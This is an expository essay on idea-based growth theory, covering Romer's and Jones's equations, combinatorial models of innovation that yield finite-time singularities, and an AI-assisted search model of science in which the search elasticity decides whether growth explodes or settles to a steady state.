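# Explosive growth in combinatorial search models of science, and the case for steady-state analysis

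## Ideas, growth rates and the steady state

Growth theory is the branch of economics that explains why output per person rises over decades and centuries. Most modern growth models trace the rise to new ideas. Some describe research as combinatorial search, in which researchers look for useful new ideas among the possible combinations of existing ones. In these models, artificial intelligence is a tool that improves the search. Such a model can produce almost any amount of growth. Because each new idea multiplies the combinations available to the next search, the growth rate can rise without limit, which is called explosive growth.

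Economists who build these models often rule out explosive growth by assumption. In *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2019) present a model in which the growth rate eventually rises without bound if AI keeps any lasting ability, however small, to exploit the growing number of combinations. They assume that this ability fades to zero, partly to avoid that result. In *AI in Science* (2026), they call explosive growth "trivial" to produce and study only changes in the steady-state growth rate. In a steady state, or balanced growth path, every quantity in the model grows at a constant exponential rate. Judging the restriction to steady states requires knowing how a model reaches one and what the other paths look like.

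### Why long-run growth comes down to ideas

Economists call ideas nonrival because any number of people can use the same idea at once. Charles Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, points out that giving a million workers computers takes a million computers, but somebody has to write the code for a spreadsheet program only once. Income per person therefore depends on capital *per person* and on the *total* stock of ideas.

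Paul Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990) illustrates the consequence with a firm that makes hard disks. The firm can double its output by building a second identical factory and hiring a second identical workforce, without designing the disk again. If it also doubles the engineering hours spent on the design, and the better disk holds 30 megabytes instead of 20, then doubling every input has tripled the storage the firm produces. Economists call this increasing returns to scale.

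Machines alone do not have this property, and adding more of them does not sustain growth in the long run. In the simplest model in *Growth and Ideas* (Jones, 2004), income per person is proportional to A^σ, where A is the knowledge stock, the amount of useful ideas an economy has at a given time, and σ measures how strongly ideas raise output. With σ = 1, income per person grows at the same rate as knowledge.

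### Two equations for the production of ideas

A knowledge production function is an equation that gives the flow of new ideas from the researchers at work and the ideas already known. In Romer's version,

dA/dt = ωAS

where dA/dt is the flow of new ideas per year, S is the number of researchers and ω is research productivity. (Romer himself counted the researchers' human capital, meaning their education and training, where *AI in Science* counts scientists.) Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of knowledge, which is simply ωS. If a million researchers produce 2 percent growth a year, they do so for ever, and two million produce 4 percent.

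Because A appears on the right-hand side, a researcher's output rises in exact proportion to everything earlier researchers found. Romer acknowledged that unbounded growth is "more like an assumption than a result of the model". He chose the proportional form partly because it made the algebra easy and partly because he saw no sign in recent history that research opportunities were running out. He noted that if a researcher's output failed to keep pace with A, people would move out of research into manufacturing and growth would slow.

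Romer also held the supply of researchers fixed, and that is where the trouble starts. If S grows by 1 percent a year, so does the growth rate itself, and 2 percent growth becomes 4 percent after about 70 years and 8 percent after 140. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrial economies contradicts this. By Jones's later count, the number of scientists and engineers doing research in France, Germany, Japan, Britain and the United States rose more than eightfold between 1950 and 1993, while American growth stayed roughly where it was. He therefore changed the equation to

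dA/dt = δL^λ A^φ, with φ below 1

where L is again the number of researchers and δ is a productivity constant. The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. At λ = 1 there is none, while at λ = 0.5 four times as many researchers find only twice as many ideas. The exponent φ nets out two opposing effects of past discovery. Old ideas help researchers to find new ones ("standing on shoulders"), but researchers also take the easy ideas first, as anglers do in a pond with a limited number of fish. A positive φ means that the help outweighs the depletion, a negative φ the reverse.

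Values of φ between 0 and 1 are easy to misread because a larger knowledge stock makes ideas easier to find, in the sense that each researcher finds more of them a year, but also lowers the stock's growth rate if the number of researchers is fixed. For example, if φ = 0.5 and the stock quadruples, each researcher finds twice as many ideas a year, but adding twice as many ideas to a stock four times as large halves the growth rate. The growth rate can stay constant only if the number of researchers keeps growing.

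### The steady-state growth rate

Write g for the growth rate of knowledge. Dividing Jones's equation by A gives

g = δL^λ / A^(1−φ)

In a steady state g is constant, so the top and the bottom of this fraction must grow at the same rate. If the number of researchers grows at rate n, the top grows at λn. The bottom grows at (1−φ)g. Setting the two equal and solving for g gives

g = λn / (1−φ)

With λ = 1, n = 1 percent and φ = 0.5, the steady-state growth rate is 2 percent. At that rate, the square root of A grows at 1 percent, as fast as the research workforce.

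The economy also returns to this rate after a disturbance. If A were growing at 4 percent, its square root would grow at 2 percent, faster than the 1 percent growth in researchers, and g would fall. If A were growing at less than 2 percent, g would rise.

φ = 0.5 is only an illustration. Jones infers a φ of about −2 from aggregate American data (if λ = 1). At that value, a research workforce growing 1 percent a year would sustain growth of only a third of a percent. His figure for the density of transistors on computer chips alone corresponds to a φ of about 0.8, at which the same workforce growth would give 5 percent. Growth rises steeply as φ approaches 1, to 10 percent at φ = 0.9 and 20 percent at φ = 0.95. At φ = 1 the denominator is zero, and no steady state exists if the research workforce is growing.

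Growth theorists call φ = 1 a knife edge. With a constant population, as Groth (2016), in *Robustness issues and scale effects*, explains, a value slightly above it produces infinite output in finite time, and a value slightly below it makes growth peter out. (Petering out does not mean that discovery stops. At φ = 0.5 with a fixed number of researchers, knowledge still grows roughly with the square of time, but its percentage growth rate sinks towards zero.)

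Over a human lifetime, though, the knife-edge case of φ = 1 is hard to distinguish from a value slightly below it. Suppose two economies start at 2 percent growth, with the number of researchers increasing by 1 percent a year and no duplication of research. If φ is 0.95 in the first and 1 in the second, then after 70 years the first grows at about 3.7 percent and the second at about 4.0 percent. Growth eventually levels off at 20 percent in the first economy but never levels off in the second.

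### A faster rate or a higher level

The formula λn/(1−φ) includes the growth rate of the research workforce, n, but not its size or δ. This leads to a distinction between growth effects and level effects that matters a great deal for AI. A growth effect is a lasting change in the growth rate. A level effect is a one-time gain in which growth speeds up for a while and then returns to its old rate, leaving the economy richer than it would have been.

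Suppose a new research tool permanently doubles δ in the economy with λ = 1, n = 1 percent and φ = 0.5. Growth jumps from 2 to 4 percent and then gradually falls. After 70 years it is still about 2.7 percent, and the knowledge stock is about 2.3 times what it would have been without the tool. Growth eventually returns to 2 percent, and the stock settles at four times its old path. A change with "only a level effect" can thus raise the knowledge stock fourfold over several generations. Groth makes the general point that convergence in Jones's model is slow, so its temporary growth effects can last a long time.

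In Romer's equation, with a constant number of researchers, the same doubling permanently raises growth from 2 to 4 percent. Knowledge is about four times what it would otherwise have been after 70 years and about 55 times after 200, and the ratio keeps rising without limit. The tool is the same in both cases, but the exponent on A differs, and that exponent can't be determined by examining the tool.

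The size of the research workforce likewise sets the growth rate in Romer's equation, which economists call a strong scale effect, and the level of income in Jones's, a weak scale effect. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, observes that population size generally affects either the growth rate or the level of income in idea-based models, because nonrival ideas bring increasing returns. A permanent research subsidy raises long-run growth in Romer's model but only long-run income in Jones's, if population growth stays the same.

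AI can still raise steady-state growth in a model of Jones's type if it changes an exponent. In the 2019 model of Agrawal and colleagues, φ measures how much of the knowledge stock one researcher can use. Search tools that improve this access raise φ and therefore the steady-state growth rate. In the worked case, raising φ from 0.5 to 0.6 permanently lifts growth from 2 to 2.5 percent. A tool that makes each search more productive without changing φ raises growth only during the transition to the steady state.

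### Four kinds of growth path

Outside the steady state, "very fast growth" can refer to paths with quite different mathematics. Toby Ord (2026) distinguishes these paths in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a study of AI systems that help build better AI systems. The same distinctions apply to any stock that contributes to its own growth.

An exponential path has a constant growth rate. At 2 percent a year, the stock of ideas doubles about every 35 years, however large it is. Romer's equation produces this path when the number of researchers is fixed, and Jones's converges to it when the number of researchers grows at a constant rate.

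A path grows faster than exponentially when its growth rate rises past every fixed level, so that it eventually overtakes any exponential. The economy with φ = 0.95 does not meet this definition, because its growth rate levels off at 20 percent. Ord's example is a quantity that grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the month after. If the growth rate keeps rising by 10 percentage points a month, the quantity follows e^(0.05t²), with t in months. It multiplies about 150-fold in ten months but stays finite at every date.

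On a double exponential path, the growth rate itself grows exponentially, for example from 2 percent to 4, 8 and 16 at equal intervals. Romer's equation produces such a path when the number of researchers grows at a constant rate. A 1988 model by Ronald Lee, which Jones uses to illustrate growth over thousands of years, also produces one. In Lee's model, more people find more ideas, the ideas raise output, and the extra output supports more people. Jones adds that the model fails for the last century, when population growth levelled off instead of accelerating.

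A finite-time singularity is stronger still, because the path reaches infinity at a definite date. The standard case is dA/dt = kA^r with r above 1. With r = 2, a starting stock of 1 and initial growth of 2 percent a year, the first doubling takes 25 years, the second 12.5 and the third 6.25. These times sum to 50 years, so the stock doubles infinitely many times before year 50.

Shrinking doubling times do not guarantee a singularity. If dA/dt is proportional to A·log(A), successive doublings take times roughly in the ratio 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. That series has no finite sum, so the path, which is double exponential, never reaches infinity in finite time. Ord gives a general test for dA/dt = f(A), where f stays positive. The time needed to reach infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting stock to infinity, and the path has a singularity exactly when that integral is finite.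 For a power of A, the integral is finite whenever the exponent exceeds 1, even at 1.001. Models that use only powers of A therefore have no case between exponential growth and a singularity.

Four economies that all start with a knowledge stock of 1 and growth of 2 percent a year show how the paths separate:

| Path | What happens to the growth rate | Stock after 25 years | After 49 years | After 100 years |
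|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Stays at 2 percent | 1.6 | 2.7 | 7.4 |
| Faster than exponential | Rises by 0.05 percentage points a year | 1.9 | 4.9 | 90 |
| Double exponential | Rises by 2 percent of itself a year | 1.9 | 5.3 | 595 |
| Finite-time singularity | Rises in proportion to the stock | 2.0 | 50 | Infinite since year 50 |

After 25 years the three accelerating economies are within about 5 percent of one another, although the equation for one of them breaks down just 25 years later. Ord concludes that for AI too, measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the form of the equation.

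Ord also doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. Growth will reach some limit first, as exponential growth in a bacterial colony does. Groth similarly observes that a model with a singularity could describe reality only temporarily, and therefore excludes the parameter values that produce one. Ord thinks a temporary description can still be good if it fits the period when most of the growth occurs.

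## Why counting combinations of ideas leads to explosive growth

Romer and Jones each assumed an exponent on A in the equation for new ideas. In a combinatorial model, the exponent follows from how many combinations the existing ideas allow and what share of them is useful. If that share stays fixed, the exponent is 2 or more, well above the knife-edge value of 1.

### Pairs and subsets

N ideas form N(N−1)/2 different pairs, because each idea can pair with N−1 others and multiplying N by N−1 counts every pair twice. A hundred ideas form 4,950 pairs and two hundred form 19,900, so doubling the number of ideas roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

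Combinations of any size are far more numerous. Each idea is either in a given combination or out of it, so N ideas have 2^N subsets, and adding one idea doubles the number. One of these subsets is empty and N hold a single idea, so 2^N − N − 1 contain two or more ideas. Matt Clancy points out in *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* that 266 ideas already have about 10^80 subsets, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. By comparison, the US patent office sorts inventions into more than 150,000 subclasses.

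Suppose one in every hundred pairs of ideas is useful, however many ideas there are. Doubling the stock of ideas then quadruples the number of discoveries. The growth rate is discoveries divided by stock, so it doubles. If a smaller share of pairs is useful, growth starts more slowly, but its rate still rises in proportion to the stock.

### A hundred ideas, round by round

Clancy illustrates this with an economy that starts with 100 ideas. In each round innovators test every pair they have not tested before. Most are worthless (his example is "chicken ice cream"), but 1 percent work, and these join the stock for the next round. Rounding down each time gives the following figures:

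| Round | Ideas at the start | Untested pairs | Useful new ideas | Growth in the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4,950 | 49 | 49% |
| 2 | 149 | 6,076 | 60 | 40% |
| 3 | 209 | 10,710 | 107 | 51% |
| 4 | 316 | 28,034 | 280 | 89% |
| 5 | 596 | 127,540 | 1,275 | 214% |
| 6 | 1,871 | 1,572,075 | 15,720 | 840% |
| 7 | 17,591 | 152,963,460 | 1,529,634 | 8,696% |

On a chart, Clancy observes, the stock looks roughly exponential up to about 1,900 ideas and then shoots upwards. The growth rates give the acceleration away sooner. They dip in round 2, because the first round had a backlog of untested pairs to work through, and then climb in every round. By round 5 each batch of new ideas outnumbers everything found before it. From then on most untested pairs lie within the latest batch, so the size of the next batch depends roughly on the square of the last one. (Somebody still has to test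 153 million pairs in round 7, and the economist Martin Weitzman's model of 1998 makes the cost of testing the brake on growth.)

Growth in this example can also stop, because each pair gets only one test. An economy that starts with 40 ideas finds 7 more in the first round, then 3, then 1, and stops at 51. Ignoring rounding, growth explodes only if the economy starts with more than about 50 ideas when 1 percent of pairs are useful, or more than about 500 when 0.1 percent are. Most equations in this literature have no such threshold, because every pair gets another chance in every period.

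### From pairs to an equation

Suppose each pair of ideas has the same small chance of producing a new idea each year. A stock of A ideas has about A²/2 pairs, so

dA/dt = kA²

where k is half the yearly chance. The growth rate is kA, which rises in proportion to the stock.

Dividing the equation by A² shows that 1/A falls by k every year. It therefore reaches zero, making A infinite, after 1/(kA₀) years, where A₀ is the starting stock. Since kA₀ is the initial growth rate, an economy that starts growing at 2 percent a year reaches infinity in 1/0.02 = 50 years, as the singular path in the earlier comparison did. At a starting rate of 4 percent it takes 25 years, and at 0.1 percent it takes a thousand. With a hundred ideas, 2 percent growth needs only one pair in about 2,500 to yield a new idea in a year.

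Solé, Amor and Valverde (2014), in *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation*, fitted an equation of this kind to American patents. For the period from 1980 onwards, the fitted exponent was close to 2, with a singularity in 2027. But earlier periods gave exponents of about 1 and about one half, and they concede that choosing which period to fit is not simple.

They also questioned whether a very old invention is as likely as a new one to be used in the next invention. In one version of their model, an invention's chance of reuse is inversely proportional to the number of inventions made since, raised to the power γ. If each new invention needs m ingredients, the exponent on the stock of inventions drops from m to m(1−γ), and the singularity remains as long as that product exceeds 1. When inventions combine in pairs (m = 2), γ must be at least 1/2 to remove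 the singularity. At γ = 1/2, an invention followed by 10,000 others is one hundredth as likely to be reused as an invention followed by only one.

If the chance of reuse falls exponentially instead, only a fixed number of recent inventions matter. The number of workable pairs stops growing and the number of inventions per year becomes constant, so percentage growth falls towards zero. This result depends on measuring an invention's age by the number of inventions made since, rather than in years. If inventions lost a fixed percentage of their usefulness each calendar year, a large enough stock of recent inventions would produce new ones faster than the old ones lost their usefulness, and there would again be a singularity.

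### Which equations reach infinity

Ord's integral test extends the calculation to any equation of the form dA/dt = f(A). A grows to infinity in finite time (a finite-time singularity) exactly when the integral of 1/f(A) is finite.

If f is proportional to A, the integral of 1/f grows like log(A), which has no upper limit. If f is proportional to A·log(A), the integral grows like log(log(A)). With natural logarithms, this is only about 5 when A is 10^80, but it also grows without limit. For A², the integral from A₀ upwards is 1/A₀, which is finite. For 2^A, each added idea halves the time the next one takes, so the total time is also finite.

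Four economies that each start with 100 ideas and find new ones at an initial rate of two a year show how much this matters:

| New ideas a year in proportion to | Time to reach 200 ideas | Time to reach a million | Time to reach infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35 years | 461 years | Never |
| A·log(A) | 32 years | 253 years | Never |
| A² | 25 years | 2 days short of 50 years | 50 years |
| 2^A | Under 9 months | Under 9 months | Under 9 months |

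The last row is correct, though it looks like a mistake. The first extra idea arrives after a little over four months and doubles the number of subsets, so the next takes about two months and the one after that about one. The waits keep halving, so infinitely many ideas arrive within 263 days.

Ord suggests that an A·log(A) equation can arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of that number, because researchers learn a little from one another. Counting combinations instead gives A² for pairs, A³ for triples, and 2^A for subsets, and all of these equations have singularities.

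Growth would not be explosive if the useful share of combinations fell fast enough as the stock of ideas grew. For pairs, growth stays exponential if the share halves whenever the stock doubles. For subsets, keeping growth exponential would require the share to fall by a factor of about 6 × 10^29 as the stock went from 100 to 200 ideas. Whether the share falls that fast is an empirical question that counting combinations cannot answer.

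Counting subsets raises a further problem, because an equation with 2^A in it makes sense only if there is a right answer to what counts as one idea. If a statistician reclassifies every idea as two smaller ones, A doubles and A² quadruples, and a different constant k can offset either change. But 2^A is squared, and no constant can offset that.

### The TAP equation

Most work on subsets uses an equation from the Theory of the Adjacent Possible, or TAP. The biologist Stuart Kauffman uses "adjacent possible" for everything that is one step away from what already exists. Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2024), in *The TAP equation*, write it as

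M(t+1) = (1 − μ)·M(t) + Σ αᵢ·C(M(t), i)

M(t) is the number of different objects, such as tools, species or ideas, at step t. A fraction μ of them disappears at each step through extinction or obsolescence. C(M, i) is the number of ways to choose i objects from M, and αᵢ is the share of those choices that produces something new. The sum runs from i = 2 to M(t), so the equation includes combinations of every size.

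If every combination succeeds and no objects go extinct, two objects become 3, then 7, then 127, then about 10^38. With a lower success rate, the number of objects barely grows for a long time and then increases sharply, almost at once. If 1 percent of combinations succeed, it takes 85 steps to get from two objects to more than 10 billion, which Cortês and colleagues take as the point of blow-up. If one in 10,000 succeeds, it takes 7,800 steps starting from two objects, but only 20 starting from ten.

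They estimate the wait as follows. One new object at least doubles the number of possible combinations, because it can replace an old object in any of them. So if the first new object takes T steps, the next takes at most T/2, the one after that at most T/4, and the total is at most 2T. With ten objects and a success rate of one in 10,000, T is about 10, so the estimate is 20 steps, which matches the simulation. With two objects and a 1 percent success rate, the estimate is too long, at 200 steps instead of 85, because a third object quadruples the number of combinations from one to four.

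Cortês and colleagues found that the blow-up still happens, only later, when large combinations are much harder to make than small ones. In the version they tried, each further ingredient divides the success rate by a factor *a*. Starting from two objects, the blow-up came after 18 steps with *a* = 10, after 144 with *a* = 100 and after 1,392 with *a* = 1,000. In the last case, only one pair in a thousand and one triple in a million succeed.

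Extinction does not produce a steady state either. With two objects and a 1 percent success rate, the critical extinction rate is 0.5 percent per step. Everything dies out if the rate is higher, and the stock grows explosively if it is lower. Setting the rate at 0.4999 percent only delays the explosion from step 85 to step 686.

*A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History* (Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues, 2018) uses an early form of the equation to explain the Industrial Revolution. In the model, people tinker with existing goods and occasionally combine two, three or four of them, such as a glider and a combustion engine to make an aeroplane. Starting from 50 kinds of goods in the year 1, the simulation stays nearly flat for most of two millennia and then takes off. Koppl and colleagues conclude that a takeoff was bound to happen somewhere and needs no special cause, such as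 English institutions or Calvinism. The model produces a curve of the right shape, but they chose its success rate to fit world output up to 2015. That rate sets the length of the wait before the takeoff, so the theory does not predict when the takeoff happens.

In one variant, Cortês and colleagues let single objects give rise to new ones without a partner, as when a designer improves last year's model. In their "two-scale" example, each object produces a new one at a rate of 1 percent per step, while only one combination in a million succeeds. The stock grows steadily at 1 percent per step for about 200 steps. Around step 210, with some 17 objects, combinations start to produce more new objects than single improvements do, and growth becomes explosive.

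During the exponential phase, there is almost no sign of the explosive growth to come. At 12 objects, combinations add only about 3 percent as much as single improvements do, and it takes about 30 more steps before combinations add more. If technology works like this, a long record of constant growth is no evidence that growth will stay constant. The example shows only that such a path is possible, since nobody has measured the two rates for a real economy.

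### Why discoveries must become ingredients

Combining ideas leads to explosive growth only if the results go back into the pool of ideas to be combined. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2024), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, show this with American patents, which they treat as combinations of the technology codes that the patent office assigns. The number of patents rose exponentially with the number of codes, as a count of subsets would suggest. But the number of codes grew only linearly until about 1980, so until then the number of patents grew exponentially over time, with no singularity.

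In this model a new patent does not create a new code, so it adds nothing to the pool of ingredients. In Clancy's example and in the TAP equation, every success becomes an ingredient at once. Real discoveries presumably fall between these cases, since a few become components of much later work and most do not. If a steady one in a hundred discoveries becomes an ingredient, the pool still follows the A² or 2^A equation, with a constant a hundred times smaller. Growth stops being explosive only if that share keeps falling as the pool grows.

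### Removing repeated discoveries

The TAP equation also counts some discoveries more than once. Two objects that produced a third at one step can produce it again at the next, and different combinations can lead to the same result. If these repeats make up a growing share of the count, the explosion might be an artefact of this repeated counting.

When every combination succeeds, the correction is easy, and Cortês and colleagues find that it changes little. The sequence 2, 3, 7, 127, 10^38 becomes 2, 3, 6, 59, 6 × 10^17. When only some combinations succeed, the modeller has to keep track of which objects already exist.

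*Super-Exponential Growth in Models of a Binary String World* (Villani and Serra, 2023) simulates discovery using strings of the letters A and B. Two strings can join, as when A and BB make ABB, or one string can split in two. The simulation starts with all 14 strings of up to three letters and performs one random operation at a time. A string counts as a discovery only the first time it appears. For example, BBA can come from joining B and BA or from splitting ABBA, but it counts once.

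For comparison, Villani and Serra solved the equation that ignores repeats. It has a splitting term proportional to the number of strings and a joining term proportional to the square of that number. Its solution reaches infinity at a finite time. The simulation followed this solution closely for as long as it ran, while exponential curves could match only parts of the simulated growth. Because a finite simulation can't reach infinity, they also applied a transformation that levels off if the growth is exponential and keeps rising if it is heading for a singularity. The transformed curve kept rising, but they caution that a curve that will eventually level off can look much the same for a long time.

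Repeats have little effect here because the number of possible strings is unlimited. There are 2^n strings of length n, and joining strings keeps producing longer ones, most of them new. But the simulation counts every new string as a discovery, whether or not it is useful. It therefore resolves the concern about double counting but doesn't test whether the useful share of combinations declines.

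In another version, combining strings uses them up, as a chemical reaction uses up molecules, and the variety of strings grows only up to a limit. This version suits materials better than ideas, which are nonrival and so aren't used up when they are combined.

### Whole numbers, time steps and a finite world

Bellina and colleagues argue that the singularity comes from treating time as continuous. Real inventions come in whole numbers, and each takes time to make. In the step-by-step TAP equation, each step adds a finite number of objects, so the stock is finite at every date, even after the supposed singularity.

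Counting items in whole numbers does not by itself prevent explosive growth. Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019), in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, studied a version of the model in which items arrive one at a time, at random moments. If only pairs combine and each pair produces a new item once a century on average, the third item takes an average of 100 years to appear. Three items form three pairs, so the fourth takes another 33 years, and four items form six pairs, so the fifth takes another 17. The average waits add up to 200 years, even though there are infinitely many of them. Steel and colleagues prove that the number of items reaches infinity in a finite time with probability one. If items can also disappear, the process either dies out or reaches infinity. Of ten simulated runs with a 1 percent disappearance rate, seven grew explosively and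 three died out.

A minimum time per step rules out a singularity. If each discovery needs at least a day before it can contribute to the next, only finitely many rounds can happen before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. Ord makes this argument for AI systems that build their successors. He adds that growth in fixed steps can still be faster than exponential. With fixed steps, the A² equation gives double exponential growth, and an equation with A in the exponent gives a tower of powers that gains a level with every step.

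In practice the difference can be small. Take the pairs equation again, with 100 ideas and 2 percent initial growth, but let new ideas enter the stock only once a year. This removes the singularity at year 50, when the stock is now about 1,800 ideas and growing 36 percent a year, but it delays the explosion by only a few years. The stock passes 100 million in year 57 and 2 trillion in year 58.

When the model counts subsets, the continuous equation is much less believable as a description of research. One second before its singularity, the 2^A economy in the table has only 124 ideas, and all the remaining growth happens within that second. If discoveries feed back only once a day, this absurdity disappears, but a stock of 108 ideas still passes 10^16 in just four days. Fixed time steps therefore rule out the infinite value and the exact date, but they don't return the economy to a steady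 state.

A stronger objection is that the world is finite, so people, laboratories and materials must all run short long before the stock reaches such numbers. But the equations contain no such limits, so, as Bellina and colleagues point out, the date of a singularity cannot be used to predict when growth will slow. The slowdown could come well before the growth rate has risen much, or after the stock has multiplied a millionfold.

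Dates predicted by fitting a growth curve to past data are unreliable. In the best-known example, Heinz von Foerster and two co-authors calculated in 1960 that the world's population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Bellina and colleagues recount that the same method would have put the date 300 years ahead in Charlemagne's time and 30 years ahead in Napoleon's. Population growth has been slowing since about 1970, after incomes rose and families became smaller, neither of which von Foerster's equation included.

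## The AI search model and the number that decides whether it explodes

The equations for pairs and subsets take the useful share of combinations as given. In *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, Agrawal and colleagues let discoveries depend on how well researchers can search, because they expect AI to change that. Their model counts subsets, the most explosive case, but limits growth in two ways. Each researcher can use only part of the knowledge stock, and discoveries rise far more slowly than combinations do. The strength of the second limit depends on the search elasticity, θ. At θ = 0 the model reduces to Jones's equation and has a steady state, but at any fixed θ above zero it has a finite-time singularity.

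### From accessible ideas to discoveries

In an economy with A ideas, one researcher can use A^φ of them, including ideas they already know and ideas they can look up. The exponent φ, called knowledge access, lies between 0 and 1. With φ = 0.5, a researcher can use 10 ideas out of 100, or 100 out of 10,000, so the share drops from 10 percent to 1 percent. Economists call this the burden of knowledge. Agrawal and colleagues point to the rising age at which people finish their PhDs and the growing size of research teams as signs of it.

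The accessible ideas form

Z = 2^(A^φ)

combinations. (This includes single ideas and the empty set, which hardly matter once the number is large.) Ten accessible ideas give 1,024 combinations and a hundred give about 10^30.

Most of these combinations are worthless, and researchers have already found many of the useful ones. The model therefore doesn't turn a fixed share of Z into discoveries. Instead, each researcher makes

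β·(Z^θ − 1)/θ

discoveries a year, where β measures discovery productivity and θ lies between 0 and 1. When Z is very large, a 1 percent rise in the number of combinations raises discoveries by about θ percent. For smaller Z the response is stronger. With θ = 0.1 and 1,024 combinations, for example, it is 0.2 percent.

At θ = 0 the formula gives zero divided by zero, so we take the limit as θ approaches 0. Z^θ equals e^(θ·ln Z), which is approximately 1 + θ·ln Z when θ is very small. Subtracting 1 and dividing by θ leaves ln Z. Since Z is 2^(A^φ), its logarithm is ln(2)·A^φ. The logarithm undoes the exponential, so a researcher's discoveries are proportional to the number of ideas they can use rather than the number of combinations those ideas form.

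With φ = 0.5 and β = 1, one researcher makes the following number of discoveries a year:

| Knowledge stock | Ideas one researcher can use | Combinations | Discoveries at θ = 0 | At θ = 0.1 | At θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1,024 | 6.9 | 10 | 1,023 |
| 400 | 20 | 1,048,576 | 13.9 | 30 | 1,048,575 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 69 | 10,230 | 1.3 × 10^30 |

With a stock of 100 ideas, it makes little difference whether θ is 0 or 0.1. With 10,000 ideas, a researcher with θ = 0.1 makes about 150 times as many discoveries as one with θ = 0.

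For the whole economy, Agrawal and colleagues multiply by L^λ, the number of researchers adjusted for duplicated effort, as Jones does:

dA/dt = β·L^λ·((2^(A^φ))^θ − 1)/θ

At θ = 0 this becomes

dA/dt = β·ln(2)·L^λ·A^φ

which is Jones's equation with β·ln(2) in place of his productivity constant δ. The rest of the economy also follows Jones, so the steady-state growth rate is again λn/(1−φ), where n is the growth rate of the research workforce.

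In the search model, φ is only an access exponent, which sets how many existing ideas a researcher can use. In Jones's model, φ also reflects the depletion of easy ideas, so it can be negative, and he estimates it at about −2 for the American economy. A negative access exponent makes no sense, because with φ = −2 and a stock of 100 ideas, a researcher could use one ten-thousandth of an idea. The search model therefore has to represent depletion through θ and β, and it cannot reproduce Jones's estimate when θ = 0 and β is constant.

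Agrawal and colleagues also use Kauffman's work on "rugged landscapes" to illustrate what θ = 0 might mean in a laboratory. Each combination is a string of ones and zeros showing which ideas it contains. A researcher who starts from a combination known to work and changes one element at a time can try about as many variants as there are accessible ideas. With ten ideas, that is ten of 1,024 possible combinations, and with a hundred ideas, it is a hundred of about 10^30. Discoveries are then proportional to A^φ, as in Jones's equation. A positive θ corresponds to searching further from the starting point, which Agrawal and colleagues expect deep learning to make possible.

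### What AI changes in the model

AI can raise φ, β or θ. Search engines and literature tools raise φ. The chapter's examples are Google, Meta (a service for finding relevant scientific papers, not the social media company) and BenchSci, which extracts reports on antibodies and other compounds from millions of papers so that scientists can choose the right ones for their experiments. Of the three parameters, only φ changes steady-state growth, provided θ ends up at zero in the intended way.

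A higher β makes every search more productive by the same percentage and, like a higher δ in Jones's equation, has only a level effect.

Raising θ means predicting which combinations will work. Examples are Atomwise, which used deep learning to pick out promising drug molecules, and Deep Genomics, which predicted what a change in DNA does inside a cell. In both cases there are far too many possible combinations to test one by one. A higher θ always means more discoveries from the same stock of ideas, and the gain is larger when researchers can access more of that stock. In the table above, raising θ from 0 to 0.1 adds 3 discoveries a year for a researcher with 10 ideas and more than 10,000 for one with 100.

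Agrawal and colleagues list three influences on θ. Nature limits which combinations can work, some workable combinations are harder to find than others, and past discoveries can lead an economy into a technological dead end. AI can help find combinations and avoid dead ends, but it cannot make a molecule bind to a protein if the chemistry does not allow it. How far AI can raise θ therefore depends on how many useful combinations remain undiscovered, and the model has no separate term for that number.

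### Research teams

An extension of the model lets researchers pool what they know. If the knowledge of a team's m members does not overlap, the team can use m·A^φ ideas and form 2^(m·A^φ) combinations. A researcher with 10 ideas can form 1,024 combinations, while two such researchers with no ideas in common can form more than a million together.

Whether the extra combinations lead to more discoveries depends, again, on θ. At θ = 0, the two researchers make a total of 13.9 discoveries a year whether they work apart or together. At θ = 0.1, they make 20 apart and 30 together. Better search tools and better ways of forming teams therefore reinforce each other.

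In the extension, a team forms around an entrepreneur who knows any given researcher with probability η, and the average team size is η/(1+η) times the number of researchers. With η = 0.1 and 50 researchers, there are 11 teams of about 4.5 people. Oddly, the number of teams depends only on η, so a million researchers would still form 11 teams, each with about 91,000 members. The extension is more useful for showing how team size and θ interact than for describing how science is organised.

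Agrawal and colleagues then allow for team members who know the same things and for teams that make the same discoveries. At θ = 0 this version also reduces to Jones's equation. The exponent on the number of researchers now measures how little team members' knowledge overlaps, and η affects only the constant in front. Email and file sharing, which make teams easier to form, would therefore change the level of knowledge but not its steady-state growth rate.

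### If θ stays above zero

The effect of a positive θ is easier to see after a change of notation. Let

x = θ·A^φ·ln 2

Then Z^θ is e^x, and the equation for the whole economy becomes

dA/dt = β·ln(2)·L^λ·A^φ × (e^x − 1)/x

Everything before the multiplication sign is Jones's equation. The last factor is the effect of a positive θ. It is 1.05 when x is 0.1, 1.7 when x is 1, about 29 when x is 5 and about 2,200 when x is 10. As long as θ is fixed, x grows with the knowledge stock, so an economy with a tiny θ starts out almost exactly like Jones's and gradually diverges from it.

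With a fixed number of researchers and φ below 1, the growth rate can fall before it rises. It falls while φ·x is less than 1 − e^(−x) and rises afterwards. For φ = 0.5, the turning point is at x ≈ 1.59. The economy reaches that point with about 530 ideas if θ is 0.1, and about 53,000 if θ is 0.01. If φ = 1, the growth rate never falls, because x always exceeds 1 − e^(−x).

Agrawal and colleagues point out that with any fixed positive θ, "even if very small", the growth rate must eventually rise without bound. Ord's integral test shows the stronger result that A reaches infinity in finite time, because once x is large, 1/(dA/dt) shrinks like e^(−x) and x grows as a power of A. This holds for every positive θ and φ, so limited access to knowledge can delay the singularity but not prevent it.

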